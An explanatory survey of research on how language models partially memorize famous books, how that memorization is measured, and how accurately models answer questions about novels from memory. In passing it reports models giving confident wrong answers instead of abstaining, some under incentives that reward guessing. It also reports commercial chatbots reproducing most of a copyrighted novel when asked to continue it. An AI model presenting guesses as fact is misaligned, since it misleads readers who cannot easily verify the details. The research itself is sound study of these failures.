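# Partial memorization and confident factual errors about well-known texts

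## What does it mean for a model to know a book only in part?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has partially memorized a book when it recognizes the work and has stored some of its wording or facts but not others. When a model answers a question about *Moby-Dick* without the novel or a search tool, which researchers call closed-book answering, it can draw only on its parametric memory. This is the information training left in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For a famous novel, this memory is often uneven. A model may recite the opening lines exactly and outline the plot soundly, then misname a ship that appears in one late chapter.

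A confident error is a false answer given as plain fact or with high measured confidence. A model that has memorized half of a book could make more of these errors than a model with no trace of it, because it might fluently make up the missing half, while the other model might decline to answer or answer so vaguely that the reader discounts it. Whether partial memorization does lead to more confident errors depends on what the model has kept of the book and on how one counts the errors.

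### How a book leaves traces in the weights

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training keeps no separate copy of the text. One pass over a sentence shifts the weights a little, and most of that shift blends into general patterns of grammar, style and subject. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) explains that some passages nonetheless survive in a very specific form, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. A model reproduces a passage exactly only if it gets every token right, so the chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities of each token.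 At 90% per token, a model reproduces a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. One of Meta's early Llama models would give the exact continuation of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* in about 35% of attempts.

Repetition in the training text makes such memorization more likely, and a famous novel appears there many times. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, give the example of *Moby-Dick*, which is held in many copies by university libraries, may appear several times in large training collections, is quoted in academic journals, and is on the public web both in excerpts and in full. When they searched the web for short strings of words from books still in copyright, the results included online archives, the review site Goodreads, where readers also post favorite quotations, and study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. For books published before 1928,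 the number of Google results for a book's phrases correlated at 0.74 with how accurately GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, restored missing character names in the book's passages. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's general popularity drives both.

A model can reproduce lines from a book it was never trained on, because those lines are quoted elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could continue the text in only four small areas, all of them famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested how well models could restore missing names in 12,916 books. Models did better on books in Books3, a collection of pirated full texts that several developers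 used for training. The benefit was larger for less popular books, probably because models also see the text of popular books in other sources.

Summaries are one of those routes. The dataset behind *Attention Flows* (2026) pairs 150 public-domain novels, averaging about 147,000 tokens, with their Wikipedia plot summaries. Such a summary retells the main events in new words and leaves out nearly everything else. This matters because retelling seems to have an effect that copying does not.

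The clearest evidence for this comes from artificial data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the biographies almost token for token but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. When a model had trained on one biography per person, the researchers could identify a person's employer from its internal states only just before the employer's name appeared in the biography, as if the fact depended on the preceding sentences. When it had trained on varied biographies, they could identify the employer as soon as the model had read the person's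 name.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found a similar pattern with larger models and made-up events. Training on varied news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries improved multiple-choice answers about the events more than training on compact lists of the same facts, even though the models had memorized most of the lists. If this carries over to novels, a model should be far better at answering questions about a plot turn that every study guide retells than about a detail that appears only once, in the book itself.

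### Wording, gist and recognition

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a passage of the training data word for word or nearly so. A model that had memorized *Moby-Dick* this way would be able to continue a paragraph as Melville wrote it. How much of a book a model appears to have memorized verbatim depends on the test. On the name-restoring task, Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 supplied the right name in 59 of 100 passages from *Moby-Dick*, compared with 98 of 100 from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A person given only the passages got no names right across the whole test.

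Gist knowledge is knowing a book's plot, characters or themes without being able to reproduce its wording. For example, a model may know that Ahab hunts the white whale that took his leg, that the whale sinks the ship, and that Ishmael alone survives. Models can retell a good deal from gist knowledge. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, once from the title and author alone and once from the full text. Summaries from the full text scored higher for most books, but those from memory sometimes scored higher for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The same two models judged which summary was more complete without having the book to check against, so a high score indicates how much a model can retell but not how much of it is true.

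A model that only recognizes a book knows even less of it. It may connect the title *Moby-Dick* with Melville, whaling and 1851 and know nothing else about the novel. Recognition can still produce correct answers that look like knowledge of the text. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from each book and asked when the book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for the 10% it had memorized least. One explanation they offer is that the model identifies the novel and recalls a stored date, without inferring anything from the prose.

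These forms of memory can occur separately. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could recite facts but could not give them in answer to a question. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document that contains them.

The terms verbatim and gist come from research on human memory, and that research also suggests where wrong details might come from. As *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes it, people whose verbatim memory of something is weak reconstruct it from the gist and from prior knowledge, and fill in details that fit. *Moby-Dick* offers a neat trap for a reader, or a model, in that position. Late in the novel the *Pequod* meets the *Samuel Enderby*, an English whaler whose captain has also lost a limb to the white whale. The limb is an arm. Anyone who holds only the gist, with Ahab's missing leg at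 the center of it, will find "a leg" the natural answer. (The question is an illustration and not a recorded error.)

Training encourages a model to produce such an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the main stage of training as fitting the statistical distribution of text, and they prove that a well-fitted model will generate some falsehoods even if its training data contain none. These errors are most common for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. The name of a minor ship also can't be worked out from other facts, but every copy of a much-copied novel repeats it, so the bound does not apply directly. Later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues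 argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

### What "more prone to confident errors" could mean

There are at least four ways a model could be more prone to confident errors about a partly memorized book than about one it has never seen. It could make more errors per question asked. It could make more errors per answer given, not counting the questions it declined. It could be more confident when it is wrong, however many errors it makes. Or its errors could be harder for a reader to notice. Evidence for any one of these does little to establish the others.

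Much of the difference between the two error counts comes from abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The accounting is short:

errors per question = share of questions answered × (1 − accuracy of the answers given)

The table applies it to three books. All the figures in its first two columns are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| Invented case | Share answered | Accuracy of answers | Errors per question | Errors per answer |
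|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen book | 20% | 5% | 19% | 95% |
| Partly memorized book | 95% | 70% | 28.5% | 30% |
| Well-memorized book | 100% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

The partly memorized book has the highest error rate of the three when errors are counted per question, which seems to support the suspicion about half-knowledge. But when the same model's errors are counted per answer, the unseen book's error rate is much higher than the partly memorized book's.

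The per-question result also depends heavily on how often the model answers questions about the unseen book. It gets 95% of those answers wrong, so if it answers 30% of the questions, it makes errors on 28.5% of them all. Above that point, the order of the first two books reverses. The error rate for the unseen book rises to 47.5% if the model answers half the questions, and to 95% if it answers all of them. On this reading, the claim is at least as much about how readily a model answers as about what it remembers.

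Researchers' instructions affect how readily a model guesses. Chang and colleagues asked models to restore missing names and required a guess even when the model was unsure. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models to answer only if confident. The two books could rank in opposite orders for the same model under these two instructions.

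Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate" with another denominator. They divide wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer fully correctly, including those it declined. Among the invented books, the rate is 19% for the unseen one, 85% for the partly memorized one and 100% for the well-memorized one. It reaches 100% because the model gives a wrong answer to each of the few questions it cannot get right. The rate shows what a model does when it doesn't know the full answer, but it would be a badly misleading guide to which book a reader should worry about.

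Tests of real models show how much abstention can affect the number of errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The other declined 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong, nearly three times as many errors for almost the same number of correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports a similar pair, with equal knowledge scores of 38.8% and error rates of 30% and 58.7%. Both sources compare different models on the same questions, whereas the claim about books compares different books for the same model, but the arithmetic is the same.

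### Confidence, and errors that pass unnoticed

A model's confidence can mean the words it uses ("I am certain that...") or a number measured from its behavior, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or how consistently it repeats that answer when asked again. The two can disagree. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

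AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. But testing whether partial knowledge makes a model more confident in its mistakes requires comparing its wrong answers about familiar books with its wrong answers about unfamiliar ones. An average over all answers would include the many correct answers the model also gives about familiar books.

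How easily an error goes unnoticed depends on the reader as well as the model. Yona and colleagues observe that more sophisticated output is harder for users to verify on their own. If a summary of *Moby-Dick* is right about Ahab, Ishmael and the sinking of the *Pequod*, a reader has little reason to check which limb the captain of the *Samuel Enderby* lost. An invented plot for an obscure novel may contain nothing the reader can confirm, and so may prompt a search. Measuring this would require counting the errors that human readers catch, which can't be computed from the model's answers alone.

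## How is the memorization of a book measured?

To test whether partial memorization leads to more confident errors, researchers first have to measure how much of each book a model has memorized. They can't read this directly off the weights, so they give the model one piece of a book and check whether it can supply another. The tests differ in how much text the model gets and how much it must give back, so the same model can appear to have memorized an eighth of a novel on one test and most of it on another.

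### The extraction probability of a passage

Researchers usually test a passage of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. They give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and compare its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the book. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, and the passage counts as memorized only if all 50 tokens match. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that this yes-or-no result can understate how much memorized text users would see. Models in everyday use choose partly at random among the probable tokens, so they may still produce the passage in a fair share of attempts when it narrowly misses being the first choice. The paper proposes measuring how likely a model is to produce the passage at least once in a given number of attempts.

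Researchers feed the model the whole passage once and record the probability it gives to each of the last 50 tokens, given all the text before that token. The product of those 50 probabilities is the chance of an exact match, called the extraction probability, p. Researchers can therefore calculate p without running the model thousands of times.

Suppose p is 0.01. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and 100 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. For n attempts the formula is:

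chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

It would take about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%.

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because a model reaches it only by giving the right token a probability of about 87%, on average, 50 times in a row.

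Requiring an exact match can also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) examines a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that one of the early Llama models would continue exactly in 14.3% of attempts. The model's most probable continuation, at 14.8%, differed slightly from the book, so the yes-or-no test would have recorded a failure. The close variants the researchers found had a combined probability of at least 71.6%. For the larger Llama 2 70B, they found 1,606 passages of the novel that counted as extracted only when they allowed close variants.

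They defined a close variant as one that differs from the book by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Most of the differences they describe are in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax, such as a space after a dash. But five tokens is a generous limit for studying factual errors, because it would also allow a wrong name or number.

### From passages to whole books

To measure a whole book, Cooper and colleagues tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

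The researchers applied this procedure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. All the books came from Books3, the collection of pirated texts. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample does not represent the whole collection.

Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Even for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most of any model tested, coverage was below 2% for most books, and the average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. But the same model had memorized essentially all of *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it could regenerate the entire novel almost word for word.

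Results also varied widely between models. The table shows coverage of *Harry Potter* for three models, all trained on Books3, at thresholds stricter than 0.1%.

| Model | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Pythia is a much smaller model, which may explain part of its low score, but the two Llama models are about the same size. A book's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model has memorized. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was also in the training data of all three models, and none of them had coverage above 0.4% at any of these thresholds.

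Memorization is uneven within books, too. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* but had consistent gaps, one of them about 45,000 characters long. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions, both containing famous quotations. A single coverage figure for a book is therefore a poor guide to which questions about it a model could answer.

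Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Much of the novel was in the weights in some form, but the model needed a long passage of the exact wording to reproduce it, and a reader's question about the book usually contains none of that wording.

Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long stretches of a book on request. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that when simply asked to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book near-verbatim and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. These figures measure near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, continuous and almost exact stretches, so scattered phrases do not count.

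### Telling memory from good guessing

A capable model can sometimes complete a sentence it has never seen because the sentence is predictable. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the 0.1% threshold.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, made this check formal by counting text as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text it cannot have seen. They first showed that short passages can be misleading. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced about 7.5% of 10-token continuations from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from articles written after its training. With 50-token continuations, the figures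 were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorization.

For books, the researchers paired each title with a recent one by the same author. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. The baseline was the highest extraction probability in the new book's own prose, after the researchers removed older text that the book quotes, including lines from Poe's "The Raven". The baselines were between 10^-27 and 10^-21, so a passage can show clear signs of memorization while falling far below the earlier 0.1% threshold.

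By this more sensitive standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. However, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^-21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that a model has memorized and can produce within a realistic number of attempts.

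For more than half of *The Da Vinci Code*, the model has thus kept a trace of the wording but has almost no chance of reciting it. Such traces might help a model answer questions about the book, or only help it recognize the book. Extraction tests cannot show which, although the difference is central to whether partial memorization causes errors.

The method also works best for living authors. Conan Doyle and Melville are dead, so researchers have no new Sherlock Holmes story or Melville novel to compare with the ones a model may have seen. They have to use a looser comparison, such as other mysteries or other English prose.

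### Restoring a missing name

Calculating extraction probabilities requires the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI did not share for its leading models in 2023. Chang and colleagues therefore devised their name-restoring task, the name cloze, which requires only a one-word answer from the model. They used software to find passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, and replaced that name with a blank. A book's score is the share of 100 passages where the model gave the right name. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have scored 0.6%.

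The test covered 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. GPT-4 restored 76% of the missing names in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 57% in *1984*. Its averages for whole groups of books were much lower: 24% for novels published before 1923, 23.5% for science fiction and fantasy, about 3% for bestsellers and romances, and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

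A correct name is weaker evidence than a 50-token match because a model can learn it in several ways, including from excerpts. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the test on freely available models, most of which averaged below 1%. They then tested an earlier OLMo model on four books at 14 saved stages of its training. Scores for two public-domain novels, one of them *Pride and Prejudice*, rose noticeably near the end, when the model was probably training on the full texts. Scores for two books still in copyright, *The Silmarillion* and *The Chosen*, did not jump in this way, though the model could already restore a name from *The Silmarillion* early in training.

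Zhang and colleagues conclude that online excerpts and quotations can raise a book's score even if the full text is missing from the training data. This conclusion rests on only four books, and the researchers could not determine exactly which texts the model was trained on at each stage. Still, it fits the evidence that models can reproduce famous quotations from books they never trained on.

Another route is recognition. Some passages from *Harry Potter* contain the word "Muggles", or dialogue in Hagrid's distinctive accent. A model could identify the book from such clues and guess the main character, who was the right answer for 29.48% of the English passages. No model's average score came close to that. A middling score might therefore come from remembering some passages exactly, or from recognizing the book and making a sensible guess. (Wrong answers carry traces of memory too, since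 they tend to be names from books the model has memorized.)

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of another method, in which ChatGPT read ten tokens from a book and had to supply the next ten. An unpublished novel scored 0.005, while the lowest score among four published books was 0.038. This method is less open to lucky guesses about the main character, but its continuations are as short as the ones that produced so many false matches on Wikipedia.

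### Popularity and the number of copies

Models reproduce famous books better than obscure ones. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested how well the base version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. A base model only continues text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave the model 500 tokens of a book at a time and scored how similar its next 30 tokens were to the book's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

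The median score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was a perfect 1. Four more books scored above 0.4, and the remaining four scored below 0.2. Two of the low-scoring books had at most two ratings on Goodreads, and Project Gutenberg added the other two only after the model's training data ended. The number of ratings is only a rough guide to a book's score. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the five higher-scoring books with 344 ratings, compared with more than 500,000 for *The Time Machine*. The researchers also could not tell whether the model did badly on the two obscure books because few copies existed or because it had never trained on them.

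The effects of a book's fame and of its repetition in the training text are hard to separate in a finished model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, separated them by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. They trained the models in pairs on the same text, but added a set of passages for one model in each pair. The passages came from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books, recent Wikipedia articles and other sources. The researchers randomly chose how many times each passage appeared, from zero to 256. They removed existing documents that matched the passages, so they knew how many copies each model was trained on.

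Researchers measured memorization in two main ways: loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the actual text, and a verbatim test, in which the model had to reproduce part of the passage. For Wikipedia passages, in the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss showed a clear difference after four copies, while the verbatim test showed one only after 16. Someone using only the verbatim test would therefore have concluded that the model had not memorized a passage that appeared four times in its training data, even though the passage had measurably affected the model.

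Besides the number of copies, memorization depends on the amount of training data and on when the passages appear in training. The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. When the researchers inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread them over the whole run.

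Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better because the rest of the training data would discuss them more. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger. This is consistent with the results on real books, because the researchers included popular and unpopular passages equally often, so the popular ones were not repeated more. Together, the findings suggest that models memorize the wording of famous books mainly because the web holds more copies of them, and that discussion of a book adds little to verbatim memory. However, the Hubble models trained on far less text than commercial ones, so the effect of discussion could be larger in practice.

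### What a verbatim score leaves out

A model that scores low on a book may still have learned the facts in it. As the *Beloved* result illustrates, the prefix may have been too short. Later training can also keep a model from reproducing text it has memorized. When Ma and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3.1 70B that Meta had trained to follow instructions, it scored low on all nine books, including *Alice*. And a model can have gist knowledge of a novel without any verbatim memory of it.

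A high score does not show that a model will answer questions correctly. The most direct evidence comes from the Hubble models, although it concerns short, artificial biographies rather than novels. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into the training data that listed details such as a person's birthplace, university and occupation, then tested whether the models could supply a missing one. Given the rest of the biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time after just 16 copies, but accuracy fell significantly when only the person's name was given. When there were many copies, a model trained on reworded biographies did better from the name alone than one trained on exact duplicates. Models also memorized some kinds of detail more readily than others, so they could know one fact from a biography but not another.

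A question about a novel is closer to the name-only test because it gives a title and perhaps a character, but none of the surrounding prose. A model might therefore continue Melville's account of the *Samuel Enderby* word for word and still answer incorrectly when a reader asks which limb the ship's captain lost. Another model might answer correctly because it learned the fact from a study guide, even if it can't recite a line of the chapter.

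## How accurately do models answer questions about books from memory?

To test how well a model answers a reader's questions about a book from memory, we need to ask it questions with known answers without giving it the book. The closest tests use benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an answer key) that researchers built for a different purpose.

### Tests designed for reading

Most of these benchmarks test how well a model reads. Researchers give it a whole novel and check whether it can find the answer to a question in the text. A model that already knows the novel could answer without reading it, a problem called contamination. To measure contamination, researchers ask the same questions again without the book. They use this closed-book run as a side check, but it also directly tests parametric memory.

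For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) recruited mainly students of English literature to write 2,305 questions about 89 novels they had already read. Each question has a short written answer and a multiple-choice version with four options. About 43% of the questions depend on one or a few neighboring sentences, such as what the Colonel says he smoked in McQueen's compartment in *Murder on the Orient Express*. Another 35% require evidence from several paragraphs or chapters. The remaining 22% concern details too minor to affect the rest of the plot, such as how many candles Madame Magloire lit for the Bishop's last dinner with Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.

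These questions are harder than those most readers would ask. The researchers first tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for weaknesses in the models' reading and memory of novels, then designed question templates around those weaknesses. One question in five asks how often something happens, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*.

The table shows the percentage of right answers from memory and with the novel supplied. InternLM2 is a family of freely available Chinese models.

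| Model | Short answer, from memory | Short answer, with the novel | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 46.9% | 60.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 22.4% | 46.0% | 51.8% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 20B | 15.5% | 32.4% | 33.1% | 49.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 14.1% | 30.9% | 33.6% | 43.5% |

GPT-4 could answer about a third of the questions without the book. Human readers who knew the novels scored 90% on a sample of 100 short-answer questions.

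GPT-4 scored much higher on multiple choice than on open questions, and luck explains only part of the difference. A model that answered 34.3% of the questions correctly from memory and guessed at random on the rest would score about 51%, ten points below GPT-4's score. GPT-4 probably identified some correct answers that it could not produce unaided, or ruled out options that did not fit the book, which it cannot do when a reader asks an open question.

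The short-answer score may understate what GPT-4 remembered. Wang and colleagues break scores down by question type only for the runs in which GPT-4 was given the novel. In those runs it answered only 21% of the counting questions correctly, so a wrong count from memory is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the scenes. The scores with the novel are also lower than they could have been, because GPT-4 could read at most 128,000 tokens at a time and the researchers cut off the end of any longer novel.

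Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models miss minor details. Later chapters never mention them again, and films, reviews and fan fiction, which spread a story more widely than the novel does, leave them out. The second reason fits the earlier finding that models learn facts best from varied retellings.

All four models are now outdated. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report in *MEMENTO* that two newer models scored much higher on the same benchmark, 67.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 71.9% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. But both had access to the full text of each book, so the scores do not show how much either could answer from memory. The researchers consider it unlikely that models memorized the novels whose texts are not publicly released, which make up more than 30% of the benchmark. This is doubtful, because the benchmark's creators withheld those texts for copyright reasons,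 and Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which is also under copyright.

### The questions that benchmark builders delete

Some researchers go further and remove every question that a model can answer from memory. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started with 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. A language model wrote 11,584 questions, using encyclopedia articles about the novels and matching passages from the books. The researchers discarded questions whose answers a web search did not confirm and questions that few people seemed likely to ask. They then had four leading models of 2025 (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer the rest without the book, and deleted every question that at least one of them got right.

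Only 1,124 questions remained, and the memory filter removed most of the others. It deleted a question if at least one of the four models answered it correctly without the book, which happened for several thousand questions. That count therefore doesn't show how accurate any single model was. The questions also drew on encyclopedia summaries, which cover the parts of a novel that other texts are most likely to retell.

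On the remaining questions, closed-book scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 11.7% for OpenAI's o1. These scores are low because the researchers had already removed most of the questions the models could answer from memory, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would answer an ordinary question about a novel.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help filter the questions, so it had already failed every remaining question once. Yet when they tested it again, it answered 10.4% of them correctly, or about 117 questions. It may have made lucky guesses or answered differently the second time, or the grading may have been inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a single closed-book attempt is not enough to show whether a model can recall a fact.

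*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, used a more lenient filter. It told three models, including GPT-5.1, to abstain if they could not confidently determine the answer, and removed only questions that more than one model got right. This eliminated 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. The two filters used different questions, models, instructions and deletion rules, so the gap between their results does not measure memory.

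### Right answers with unreliable quotations

Lin (2026), in *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, tested a model's memory of a single work, *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel with 120 chapters and about 400 named characters. Lin was developing a search system for long novels and, for comparison, put 104 questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 without supplying any text. Each answer had two parts, and the model had to get both right. A second model graded the answers against the relevant chapters.

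The reported score is 44.1%, but the grader returned a verdict on only 59 of the 104 answers. If the other 45 were all wrong, the score would be 25.0%. A later set of 120 questions about different chapters gives a firmer figure, because only seven verdicts were missing. On that set, the closed-book model answered 27.4% of the graded questions correctly. (Lin warns against comparing the two sets, which differ in difficulty.)

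In the later set, the model got 41% of general questions right, 23% of those tied to a particular place, and 19% of those tied to a particular time in the story. Each group had only 31 to 43 graded answers, so the differences are uncertain. Still, one would expect them from a model with gist knowledge, which may correctly answer how two characters are related but not who was in the room before a certain event.

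For the first set, Lin also checked the passages the model offered as evidence. A program searched the relevant chapters for each quoted fragment of eight or more characters, and the evidence passed only if every fragment matched exactly. None of the 104 answers passed. In 67 cases no fragment matched, in 12 only some did, and the other 25 responses were malformed.

This doesn't mean that the model invented 104 scenes. Even when it was given the chapters, it passed the check only 51% of the time, and it failed most often because it had reworded part of a passage. A genuine quotation from another chapter would also fail, and one from another edition might, since the novel survives in several versions with different wording.

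At least 26 of the model's answers were right, but none of them came with fully exact quoted evidence. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the quotation beneath it is genuine. A quotation also doesn't show that the model looked anything up, because here it had no text to consult. A reader with a searchable copy of the book can check a quotation's wording directly, which is much easier than checking a claim about a character's motives.

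### Summaries written from memory

A model answering a question has to address one particular fact, while a model writing a summary can leave out facts it can't recall. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for detailed plot summaries of well-known books, giving them only the title and author. The models included Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o mini and several small open ones. Coronado-Blázquez compared their summaries with human-written ones from the study site SparkNotes, whereas Fu and colleagues compared machine summaries with each other.

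All six models also served as judges and scored every summary from 1 to 10. A score of 6 means a summary has most of the major plot points but misses key details or characters. A score of 7 means it covers all the major events and characters but simplifies subplots or themes. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and the highest average was 7.46, for *Pride and Prejudice*. The models apparently knew the main story of most books but were less reliable on details and subplots.

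Coronado-Blázquez also used an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. It gave values near 0.9 out of 1 for all six models, and the judges sometimes gave very different scores to summaries with almost identical values. Changing who does what in one scene can make a summary wrong while leaving it very similar to a correct one.

The scores do not separate omissions from errors, however, and a summary that skips a subplot is much less misleading than one that makes up the book's ending. The judges compared each summary only with the SparkNotes version, so they could not confirm true details that SparkNotes leaves out. Models were told to include "every key development" and were not invited to admit gaps, which may have encouraged them to make things up. Scores did not differ noticeably by a book's age, genre or length, but every book was well known, so the results do not show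 how models would summarize obscure ones.

### Separating memory from reading

A model given a book's text may still rely partly on memory. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. Quotation attribution means identifying which character speaks each line of dialogue. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, the text of each chapter in sections and a list of the characters. The model named the right speaker for about 91% of quotations across 22 novels and 89% across six others.

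Many of the novels are classics, so the model might simply have remembered who says what. The researchers first checked for this with Chang and colleagues' name-restoring test, but the model scored zero on 13 of the 28 novels, including *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, on which GPT-4 had scored 42%.

They therefore designed a test in which the answer from memory differs from the answer in the text. In a passage from *Persuasion*, for example, they changed Captain Wentworth's name to "Captain Stone" throughout. They then gave the model the altered passage with the book's title and author, and asked who speaks a certain line. A model that relies on the passage will answer "Stone". "Wentworth" no longer appears there, so a model that gives that name is probably drawing on memory.

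For *The Age of Innocence*, the model gave the original name 27% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. For *Pride and Prejudice*, the figures were 23% and 59%. For *Dorian Gray*, it gave the original name 22% of the time, although it scored zero on the other test. According to the instructions, the model had seen the book in training and had to guess even if unsure. This wording may have encouraged it to use its memory.

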